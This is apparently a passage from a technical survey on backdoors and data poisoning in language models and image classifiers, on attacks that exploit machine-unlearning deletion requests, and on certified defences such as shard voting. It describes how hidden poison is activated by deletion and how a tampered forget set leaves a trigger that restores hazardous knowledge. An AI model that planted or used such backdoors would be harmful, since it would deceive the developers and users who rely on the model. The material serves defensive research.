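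The effect may also depend on how similar the triggers are. All eight triggers in the main experiments were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of words in general. In a small test, the team gave the positive-description backdoor a trigger made of emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The pair was a poor choice, since other backdoors had stronger effects on each other. The experiments also didn't include triggers based on writing style or topic, or backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

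Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence might design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model. The fixed-sentence backdoors show that some kinds can resist removal even without being designed to. The defence can also leave the model worse off than before if the backdoor that the developer planted survives removal.

The extra training may itself be a problem for a company with a downloaded model. Planting and removing the backdoors took 70 updates, or about 290 million tokens. Qwen3-1.7B's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 60% to 54%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 75% to 70%. Llama 3.1 8B lost only about one point. Bouger and colleagues attribute the Qwen models' losses to the additional training text rather than the backdoors, so a better choice of text might avoid them.

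## Can deletion requests be used to attack a model?

Deletion requests can be used to attack a model, at least in experiments. Researchers have used them to slow unlearning, to activate poison that previously had no visible effect, and to damage a model's knowledge of subjects that the requests did not cover. In a related attack, whoever runs the unlearning produces a model that only appears to have unlearned the data. Exact unlearning does not defend against hidden poison, because it produces the very model that the attacker planned for.

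| Attack | What the attacker must control | Models tested | Would exact unlearning stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing frequent retraining | Some training examples, and requests to delete them | Linear classifiers | Yes, but only by giving up the faster method |
| Hidden poison | Some training examples, and requests to delete part of them | Image classifiers | No |
| Tampered forget set | The unlearning process | Language models with 7 billion parameters | Yes, if a trustworthy party carried it out |
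| Damage to unnamed subjects | Deletion requests, plus access to the model or a similar one | Language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters | Probably |

### Forcing frequent retraining

Some approximate unlearning methods guarantee a result close to a retrained model. Each quick update adds a little error, so the method tracks an upper bound on the total error and retrains from scratch when that bound gets too high. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) showed how an attacker can trigger this retraining. The attacker contributes correctly labeled examples, slightly altered so that deleting them raises the bound unusually fast, and later asks the developer to delete them one by one.

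The attack targeted simple linear classifiers. For a classifier that told two handwritten digits apart, the developer could normally handle 132 deletions between retrainings, but only about eight under attack. On three other datasets, this number fell by 67% to 79%. Accuracy barely changed, so the developer would notice only the extra computation. The attacker didn't need the developer's training data, because similar data worked about as well.

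Earlier research found that retraining took about 1,000 times as long as a quick update. At that ratio, the attack on the digit classifier makes the average deletion take about 13 times as long, but this is still only about a ninth of the time it would take to retrain for every request.

The developer can make the model less sensitive to individual examples, for example by penalizing large weights more strongly. With a stronger penalty, the attacked digit classifier handled 512 deletions between retrainings instead of eight, but its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92%. Filtering out influential examples would also discard some honest ones. An attacker can't slow down a method that always takes the same number of steps, but those steps may not fully remove the altered examples' influence.

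This attack matters less to a developer who handles deletions by retraining a LoRA adapter, because the compute required doesn't depend on who asks for the deletion. The developer can also combine several requests into one training run.

### Hidden poison

An attacker can plant two sets of examples that cancel each other out, then request the deletion of one set. Suppose the one-number hotel model learns from four guests who each gave the hotel 8 out of 10. A competitor plants a 6 and a 10, which leave the average at 8, and later asks the developer to delete the 10. Exact unlearning then lowers the model's number to 7.6, the average of the remaining five scores.

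The developer has carried out the request perfectly. The 6 is still in the retain set, so a model retrained without the 10 should reflect it. An approximate method could protect the hotel only by failing to match the retrained model, so better unlearning makes this attack more reliable.

Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the attack on image classifiers in *Hidden Poison*, using retraining from scratch as the unlearning method. Their poison made the classifier mislabel one chosen image after the deletion. All the planted images had correct labels and looked almost unaltered. The attacker had to be able to calculate gradients on a trained model, for instance by having the training data.

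On CIFAR-10, the masking images hid working poison in at least 70% of runs for four types of network and about 30% for two others. Overall accuracy changed little. On two sets of larger photographs, the poison itself worked in only 25% to 50% of runs, although the attacker had altered about 13% of the training data. Each setting had at most ten runs, so these percentages are rough. Di and colleagues point out that an attacker can rehearse privately until an attempt works and choose when to activate the attack, such as just before an election.

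Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, used the same principle for a backdoor. The attacker planted correctly labelled images in about 4% of the training data and later requested the deletion of 250 of them. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Unlearning method | Attack success, before and after deletion | Clean accuracy, before and after deletion |
|---|---|---|
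| SISA (exact) | 9% → 89% | 91% → 91% |
| PUMA (approximate) | 14% → 87% | 93% → 81% |
| One-step gradient ascent (approximate) | 13% → 88% | 93% → 83% |

The exact unlearning method worked best for the attacker because it activated the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. The approximate methods visibly reduced accuracy, but deleting the same number of clean images reduced it by a similar amount, so the drop is not a useful sign of an attack.

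Inspecting the examples submitted for deletion may not help. In the attack described in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025), every image in the forget set is unaltered and the poison stays in the training data. Zhao and colleagues object that the attacker may ask to delete images the model never trained on, which a careful service would refuse. When they restricted the attack to real training records, its success rate still rose from 16% to 77% under SISA, but only from 21% to 39% under gradient ascent.

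Exact unlearning can also put other people's privacy at risk. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks in which someone deletes their own records to learn about records that remain.

The best defence against hidden poison is to find it before training, but this may be difficult. Di and colleagues found that their poisoned and masking images had similar internal representations, and they expect filters such as SEVER to miss them. However, they report that other researchers later found defences against the poisoning technique they used. Repairing a model after a deletion request activates the poison looks less promising. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, pruning neurons weakened the backdoor only when it also seriously damaged ordinary accuracy.

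A developer could respond to a partial deletion request by removing everything the same contributor supplied. This would remove both the poison and the examples that mask it, unless the attacker had spread them over several accounts. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) describes another proposal, called "healing", which uses substitute examples to protect the model. But a substitute that preserves too much of the deleted example's effect might defeat the purpose of an honest request.

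### A model that only seems to have forgotten

The next attack requires control of the unlearning process. Someone could release an open model, announce that they have removed hazardous knowledge from it, and leave in a trigger that brings the knowledge back. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that tampering with a tenth or less of the forget set is enough to do this.

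They tested two approximate methods: negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model away from its old answers, and representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles its internal representations of the unwanted material. Some of the results, as scores out of 100, were:

| Test and method | Original model | Honest unlearning | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
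| Reproducing text from books, NPO | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Answering questions about the books, NPO | 45.8 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Hazardous biology questions, RMU | 67.1 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 58.1 |
| Hazardous biology questions, NPO | 67.1 | 22.8 | 29.1 | 38.7 |

Without the trigger, the tampered models mostly looked like models unlearned without tampering. How much forgotten knowledge the trigger restored varied a lot between unlearning methods. On a set of news articles, it raised the RMU model's question-answering score by less than two points.

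The weakness here is in the unlearning itself. Exact unlearning by a trusted party would prevent the attack, because a model that had never trained on the books would have nothing for a trigger to recover.

A user who already has a suspect model might weaken the trigger by blocking attention to the first few tokens of an input, because this attack depends on the disproportionate attention that language models give those tokens. When Shang and colleagues blocked attention to the first eight tokens, the score for reproducing text fell from 90.7 to 0.1, but the question-answering score fell only to 40.8, compared with 32.9 without the trigger. Scores on ordinary tasks dropped slightly, and the backdoor remains in the weights.

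One recommendation is to test unlearned models with a range of triggers and publish the results. This would catch careless attackers, but a user can't try every possible trigger. Someone who needs stronger assurance should run the unlearning themselves or choose a model whose developer excluded the material from training.

### Damage to subjects that no request named

An attacker may be able to use deletion requests to damage a model without poisoning any data. A language model represents more subjects than it has independent directions, so its representations of apparently unrelated subjects can overlap. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that an attacker can exploit this by requesting the removal of permitted subjects that overlap with the real target. The attacker needs access to the model's internals or to another model from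 the same family.

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on general facts, medical terms and social groups. A separate language model scored their answers to simple questions from 0 to 1. The table averages the results over the three areas and two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO. Its last column shows the effect of the team's defence, Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection (SAUP).

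| Model and subjects | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, targets that no request named | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Llama, subjects named in requests | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Llama, unrelated subjects | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, targets that no request named | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, subjects named in requests | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, unrelated subjects | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

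The unnamed targets' scores fell at least as much as those of the subjects the provider was trying to remove. After one attack, Llama described Australia as a science-fiction film. Honest requests could cause similar damage by accident, but probably much less often. Random requests of the same size lowered the targets' scores by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.33 for the attack.

These results depend as much on crude unlearning methods as on the attackers. Retraining the model without some pages about an unrelated subject would presumably leave its knowledge of Australia intact, but few providers can afford to repeat pre-training for a deletion request.

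SAUP works around the existing unlearning method:

1. The provider lists subjects it wants to protect. SAUP compares the model's activations for these and the requested subjects, using the same questions for each, and flags protected subjects whose activations closely match a requested one.
2. The provider carries out the unlearning as usual.
3. SAUP retrains the model on the flagged subjects and some unrelated ones. It also keeps training against the requested subjects and pushes the overlapping representations apart.

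The difficulty is that restoring a protected subject can also revive a requested one. Let g_p be the gradient of the loss on the protected subject and g_d the gradient for the subject to be deleted. SAUP replaces g_p with

g_p − max(0, (g_p · g_d) / ‖g_d‖²) g_d

This removes any part of the repair that would also restore the deleted subject. For example, if g_p is (2, 1) and g_d is (1, 0), the corrected gradient is (0, 1).

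On Llama, SAUP restored most of the damaged knowledge, but it also restored about two-fifths of the lost knowledge about the subjects that were supposed to be deleted. Someone with a valid reason for deletion might not accept that. The tests also placed every target on the protected list, so they don't show what happens to subjects the provider forgot to include.

### Screening requests

Before acting on a deletion request, a service should check that the model was trained on the example. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked services that unlearn by gradient ascent to delete altered images that had never been in the training set. With forget sets of 10 to 100 images, accuracy fell as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. An attacker who could only query the model's loss did nearly as much damage.

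When the altered images closely resembled real training images, none of six verification schemes stopped the attack without also rejecting many valid requests. Exact unlearning would ignore these requests, because there is nothing to remove. An approximate method should be safer if the developer unlearns the original record instead of the file the requester sends, but this requires keeping the training data.

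Checking records doesn't stop an attacker from deleting their own masking examples. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) proposes looking for examples that the model is unsure about, because masks and poison pull it in opposite directions. The score is

1 − (sum of the squared class probabilities)

Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a score of about 0.04, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.48. Before any deletions, this score separated masks for a standard backdoor from clean images with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.92. When the developer split the data into five shards, as SISA does, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.79. Comparing the shard models' predictions worked better, with an average AUC of 0.81 across the settings tested.

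At an AUC of 0.81, honest and malicious requests still overlap considerably, so refusing suspicious ones would turn away honest people, especially those with unusual records, such as the wheelchair user who gave the hotel a 3.

More shards also make the attack harder. On CIFAR-10, using nine shards raised the number of poisoned images needed from 300 to 1,500, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 78%.

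### Checking the model after deletions

Scanning the model before release is not enough. While masks suppressed the backdoor, one detector in the same study gave an average score of 1.06, below its alarm threshold of 2, and another did no better than guessing. Existing scanners are more likely to find the backdoor once it is active, but running them after every deletion takes a lot of computation.

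The backdoor can also appear gradually. On handwritten digits, the attack success rate was 5% at the start, 17% after the developer had deleted half the masks, 59% after 80% of the masks, and 94% after all of them. Small changes can add up, so developers should compare each new version with the original release as well as the previous version.

Checks on a language model's answers can miss damage too. When Li and colleagues asked Llama for definitions after unlearning with NPO, the check did not flag 25% to 35% of the subjects that SAUP classified as vulnerable. Asking all three questions left 5% to 18% unflagged. SAUP predicts damage from overlap, so some of those subjects may have been unharmed.

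### Realism and the right to erasure

Hidden poison is hard to use. The attacker must get examples into the training set and keep the ability to delete them, and the developer must respond to the deletion request by changing the model as well as the stored data. The evidence cited here comes from image classifiers, so the attack's success rates may not carry over to fine-tuned language models. None of the seven incidents reported in 2025 and 2026 involved a deletion request. Releasing a tampered open model seems a more realistic attack, because the attacker only has to publish the model and persuade people to use it.

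Most evaluations of unlearning reveal little about either honest or hostile requesters. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that researchers usually choose the forget set at random, but real people have reasons for their requests.

The law limits how strictly developers can screen deletion requests. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to erase personal data "without undue delay" after a valid request. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2021 US settlement that extended deletion to models, and draft British guidance suggesting that erasure might require retraining or deleting a model. Li and colleagues therefore assume that a provider can't refuse a legitimate request.

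A suspicion score is therefore a better reason to investigate a request than to refuse it. The developer could delete the stored record at once, examine the contributor's other examples, and test the updated model before releasing it. Handling requests in batches would make these tests more practical, but people would wait longer for the model itself to change, and how long they must wait is both a legal and a technical question.

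## What protection can be proved?

A developer can prove that a limited number of changes to the fine-tuning data could not have altered a given output. The strongest proofs come from training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote, which can require hundreds of times more computation for each answer. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers every attack within its limit, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas tests of filters and robust training algorithms show only how well they worked against the attacks researchers tried. A certificate doesn't cover a backdoor that was already in the base model, because all the voting models inherit it.

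### Voting across shards

The best-known method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA). It has three steps:

1. Assign every training example to one of S shards, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example's own content.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Give each new input to all S models and output the most common answer.

Adding or removing one example changes one shard, so it can flip at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that shard's model. A flipped vote can move from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by at most two. After k changes, the lead has shrunk by at most 2k votes, so a lead of at least 2k + 1 survives.

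Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because it removes the old version from one shard and may add the new version to another. Training must also be deterministic, so that an untouched shard always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples in each shard and fixing the random seeds.

A larger certificate requires more shards, which leaves each model with very little data. To withstand 100 planted reviews in a set of 10,000, the hotel classifier would need at least 201 shards, with fewer than 50 reviews in each. DPA certified the correct answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions on handwritten digits, but only 20 on traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. If the attacker can change only labels, each model can also safely learn from all the training images without their labels. A version of DPA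 that does this certified half of the images against more than 600 changed labels on the digits and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

If a model needs about n examples to learn a task, a dataset of N examples can be split into about N/n useful shards, and the certificate can cover at most about N/(2n) changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat better certificates by reusing each example in several models. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both this method and plain sharding are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, because a pre-trained language model can often learn a new task from few examples, which allows more shards.

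### Why text needs a different certificate

A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. An attacker who can change the third token may change everything after it, even if the tenth token had a large lead.

Most changes to a text are harmless, but a certificate that treats every change as a failure does not distinguish them from harmful ones. For example, "You can cancel free of charge until Friday" and "Free cancellation ends on Friday" differ from the first token but tell a guest the same thing. Changing "Friday" to "Sunday" alters only one word but could cost the guest money.

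*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) defines two properties. An output has stability against k changes to the training data if no attack making those changes can alter any of its tokens. It has validity if no such attack can make the ensemble produce a particular harmful output, even if the wording changes in other ways.

To certify a passage, the models vote on one token at a time, each continuing from the text chosen so far. The passage is only as secure as the token that takes the fewest changes to alter. If the attacker can't make enough changes to alter the winning token at any single position, the first token stays the same, so the vote on the second starts from the expected text, and so on to the end. To certify validity, the developer supplies the beginning of a harmful sentence and calculates how many changes it would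 take for the sentence's next token to win the vote.

Validity covers only the harmful outputs on the developer's list. Ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach". Validity is more useful when outputs come from a fixed set, such as the tools an agent can call.

### How many votes must move?

Suppose 40 shards vote on the next token, with 20 votes for A, 18 for B and 2 for C. A leads by two votes, but the rule above requires a lead of three to certify a choice against one change, so A is not certified. Moving one vote from A to B would produce a 19–19 tie, which A would win only if the tie-breaking rule favoured it.

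But B may be a harmless synonym, and C the token that the developer fears. Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, finds the cheapest way to make C win. The attacker should always take votes from whichever token is ahead:

| Votes moved to C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| 11 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 12 | 13 | 13 | 14 |

The first two votes move from A to C, which leaves A level with B. The next ten come from A and B in turn, and the last puts C ahead. Making C win takes at least 12 changes, because after 11, C would have at most 13 votes while A and B would have at least 27 between them, so one of them would have at least 14.

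Anyone implementing TPA should check this calculation, because the formula in the paper appears to return 14 here, which is C's final number of votes. Subtracting the two votes C started with gives the number of changes, 12. The two numbers are equal when the harmful output starts with no votes.

### Certified tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker tested TPA on an agent that chose among 150 tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a LoRA adapter for a 1-billion-parameter model on each shard. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to make 249 changes to the training data, equal to 0.5% of the examples, before the ensemble called a different valid tool. Fewer than 100 poisoned examples were often enough to plant a backdoor in a single fine-tuned model.

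A certificate of 249 is about the most that 500 votes can give, so the models must have been almost unanimous. But the ensemble chose the right tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. When the ensemble calls the wrong tool, a certificate shows only that a small amount of poison didn't cause the mistake. The paper doesn't report a result for one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much sharding reduced accuracy.

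These figures are harder to apply to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting certificates also cover backdoors if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. Ghitu and Wicker, however, list triggered backdoors as an open challenge. The two positions are compatible because each certificate applies to one exact input. If a prompt contains the trigger, a certificate calculated for that prompt is still valid. But a median over ordinary prompts doesn't show how many triggered prompts would get a useful certificate, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this beforehand.

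### Certified preference tuning

The preference-tuning tests used DPO on models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They used only 20 shards, so no certificate could cover more than nine changes. The table shows the average number of tokens certified from the start of an answer, as a range over the three models. The run-off is a second vote between the two leading tokens.

| Guarantee and method | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
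|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, plain vote | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Stability, with run-off | 8.0–8.3 | 3.2–4.5 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Validity, TPA | 20.5–25.4 | 18.5–21.8 | 8.2–9.2 |
| Validity, TPA over many prompts | 25.6–26.6 | 24.3–25.0 | 21.2–22.9 |

The paper's headline result of eight stable tokens therefore holds only against a single change and with the run-off. Against nine changes, about one token is stable. Validity lasts longer because the attacker has to produce a particular unsafe answer rather than any different answer.

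The last row is a collective guarantee, which limits how many prompts in a batch an attacker can corrupt but doesn't identify which ones are safe. It assumes the attacker has to succeed on many prompts with the same few changes, for example by keeping up a false answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Flipping the shards that matter for one prompt may do little for another, so the same number of changes achieves less.

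Voting also helped against an attack far beyond the certified limit. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data to make models mention a subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger. In the two cases where the attack on a single model worked best in its family, the ensemble cut its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% and from 40.5% to 2.9%. The ensemble lowered the success rate in all 24 comparisons, although some of the single models had barely responded to the attack.

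The certificates can't explain this result, because poisoning 10% of the data would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. Part of the improvement may come from shorter training, since each voter trained for 250 updates and the single model for 5,000. A useful control would have been one model trained for 250 updates on one shard.

Ghitu and Wicker also conclude that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. Their evidence is weak, because the tests differed in almost everything else. The fine-tuning test used 500 shards and had the model choose tools, while the DPO tests used 20 shards and had other models write free text. A fair comparison would train the same model for the same task with the same number of shards.

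### The cost of asking 500 models

Training the ensemble takes little extra computation, because each example goes into only one shard. Ghitu and Wicker report that they could train and deploy the 500 adapters in under two hours on one graphics processor. But answering took 150 seconds when the models ran one after another on that processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel can bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but it needs far more hardware.

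Tuning only the last three of the model's 16 layers let the system answer up to 5.9 times as fast, because the first 13 layers are then identical in every voter and need to run only once per input. The median certificate fell from 249 changes to 163, or 0.33% of the data. Accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, a large loss given that an answer would still take about 25 seconds on one processor.

Voting on five-token phrases instead of single tokens also cuts the computation needed to check validity to about a fifth, and the guarantees in the tests were similar. Longer phrases split the votes more, because models may word the same meaning differently. Some phrases late in an answer had surprisingly strong certificates, which the paper attributes to models giving stock refusals. A strong certificate can therefore be a sign that the models have learned to give the same unhelpful answer.

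### Sharding also makes deletion cheaper

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, or SISA, an exact unlearning method that uses the same division of data. With S equal shards, a deletion affects only one model, so handling it takes about 1/S of the computation of full retraining.

Dividing each shard into slices can reduce retraining further. The developer adds the slices to training one at a time and saves the weights before adding each one. Retraining can then restart from the last weights saved before training included the deleted example. With R slices per shard, this speeds up a single deletion by a further factor of up to (R + 1)/2, but the developer must keep the saved weights.

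The measured savings were much smaller because the developer had to handle several requests. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large photo collection, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast. If those requests fall at random, they affect about 17 of the 20 shards, which leaves little retraining to avoid. ImageNet accuracy also fell by 19 points, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. Starting from a pre-trained model reduced that loss to about two points, which again favours fine-tuning.

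Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy and explicitly excluded poisoning. But combined with a voting certificate, it could help a developer who has found only part of the poison. Suppose the hotel company trains 250 models on its 10,000 reviews and finds 60 of 100 planted ones. Removing those 60 means retraining about 53 models, roughly a fifth of the original work. The 40 that remain can't have changed any answer that leads by at least 81 votes after retraining. SISA with five or ten shards couldn't offer this guarantee, because a vote among five models can be certified against at most two changes, and a vote among ten against at most four.

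### Bounding the weights during training

Another kind of certificate needs only one model. It calculates every set of weights that training could have produced if an attacker had changed up to n examples, then checks whether they all give the same answer. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced a version that works with any gradient-based optimiser. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it to deletions and privacy.

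The simplest version keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Both start at the weight's initial value. At every update, the developer clips each entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, so that n poisoned examples can add at most nκ to the sum. For a batch of b examples, the largest possible average gradient for one weight is

(sum of the b − n largest upper limits + nκ) / b

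The smallest possible average uses the b − n smallest lower limits and subtracts nκ.

Suppose a weight starts at 0, four examples give gradients of −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and an attacker can replace one example. Let κ be 1 and the learning rate 0.1. The largest possible average gradient is (−0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 1)/4 = 0.3, and the smallest is (−0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 1)/4 = −0.375. After one update, the weight must be between −0.03 and 0.0375. Without poisoning, it would be 0.005. The next gradients depend on the weight's value, so they become ranges too and the uncertainty grows.

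After training, an answer is certified if the lowest possible score for its class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The proof covers one order of the data, one set of starting weights and fixed training settings. The calculation usually less than doubles the training time, but its limits are often too wide to be useful because it assumes the attacker can choose the worst examples separately for every weight and put all the poison in every batch. A real attacker can do neither. Large batches and short training runs therefore give the best certificates.

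DPA always gave stronger guarantees than Abstract Gradient Training on handwritten digits with changed labels, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues did not test any language models, but they did fine-tune the last layer of a small network to recognise a retinal disease it had not seen before. Once about 600 of the 6,000 labels in a batch could be wrong, they could no longer prove that the fine-tuned model was better than the original.

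The method can also certify that an answer would stay the same after a limited number of deletions. A service could then keep giving that answer while it retrains, as long as deletion requests stay within that limit. The bounds are tighter for deletions than for poisoning, because removing an example can't introduce an arbitrary new gradient.

More exact calculations can give much narrower ranges, but they take far longer. On a toy problem with 128 examples and ten weights, the simple method took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. Solving for all the training steps together took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) also includes the final prediction in the same calculation. This method finds the worst possible attack and proves that no worse one exists,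 but so far it works only for small linear models.

### What certified unlearning promises

Certified unlearning puts numbers on how close an unlearned model is to a reference model that never used the forget set. The method for linear classifiers that Marchant and colleagues attacked adds random noise to the training objective, then estimates how the best weights would move if an example were removed. The noise has to hide the error in this estimate, so its size sets the error bound that triggers retraining:

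σε / √(2 log(3/(2δ)))

where σ is the size of the noise. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.0001, the threshold is about 0.23σ. More noise allows more deletions between retrainings but makes the model less accurate.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give a method that works for neural networks and makes no assumptions about the loss. It shortens the model's list of weights w to a maximum length C₀, then fine-tunes on the retain set for T updates of the form

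w ← w − γ(clipped gradient + λw) + random noise

where γ is the learning rate, λ controls an optional pull towards zero, and the gradient has a maximum length C₁. Without that pull, the certificate requires noise with variance

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

With ε at 1 and δ at 0.00001, the noise added to each weight over the whole run has a standard deviation more than ten times C₀, although C₀ is the maximum length of the entire list of weights. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice and report better results than earlier methods. But *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) found that this kind of unlearning cut a small image model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 updates of fine-tuning didn't restore it. The paper proposes adding noise to one block of weights at a time, which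 keeps the certificate and lowers accuracy less.

The certificates may also require more noise than necessary. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tested a related method, which clips the weights at each update, for remaining traces of the forget set. Its lower bound on ε was zero in every setting, even one where the certified value was 100,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. A lower bound of zero doesn't prove that no trace remains, but it suggests that the certified bounds are very conservative.

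If the forget set contains all the poison, the certificate limits the chance that a backdoor survives:

chance after unlearning ≤ exp(ε) × chance in the reference model + δ

If ε is 0.5 and the reference model has a 2% chance of showing the behaviour, the chance after unlearning is at most about 3.3%, plus δ. Koloskova and colleagues use a reference model trained without the forget set and then put through the same noisy fine-tuning. A badly damaged model can therefore satisfy the certificate if the reference model would be damaged in the same way.

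The definition applies in both directions, so a close match is harmful if the developer missed enough poison for the reference model to have the backdoor too. If the reference model has a 95% chance of containing the backdoor and ε is 0.5, the unlearned model has at least about a 58% chance. Heavy noise might destroy the backdoor in both models, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that, so the developer would still have to test for the backdoor.
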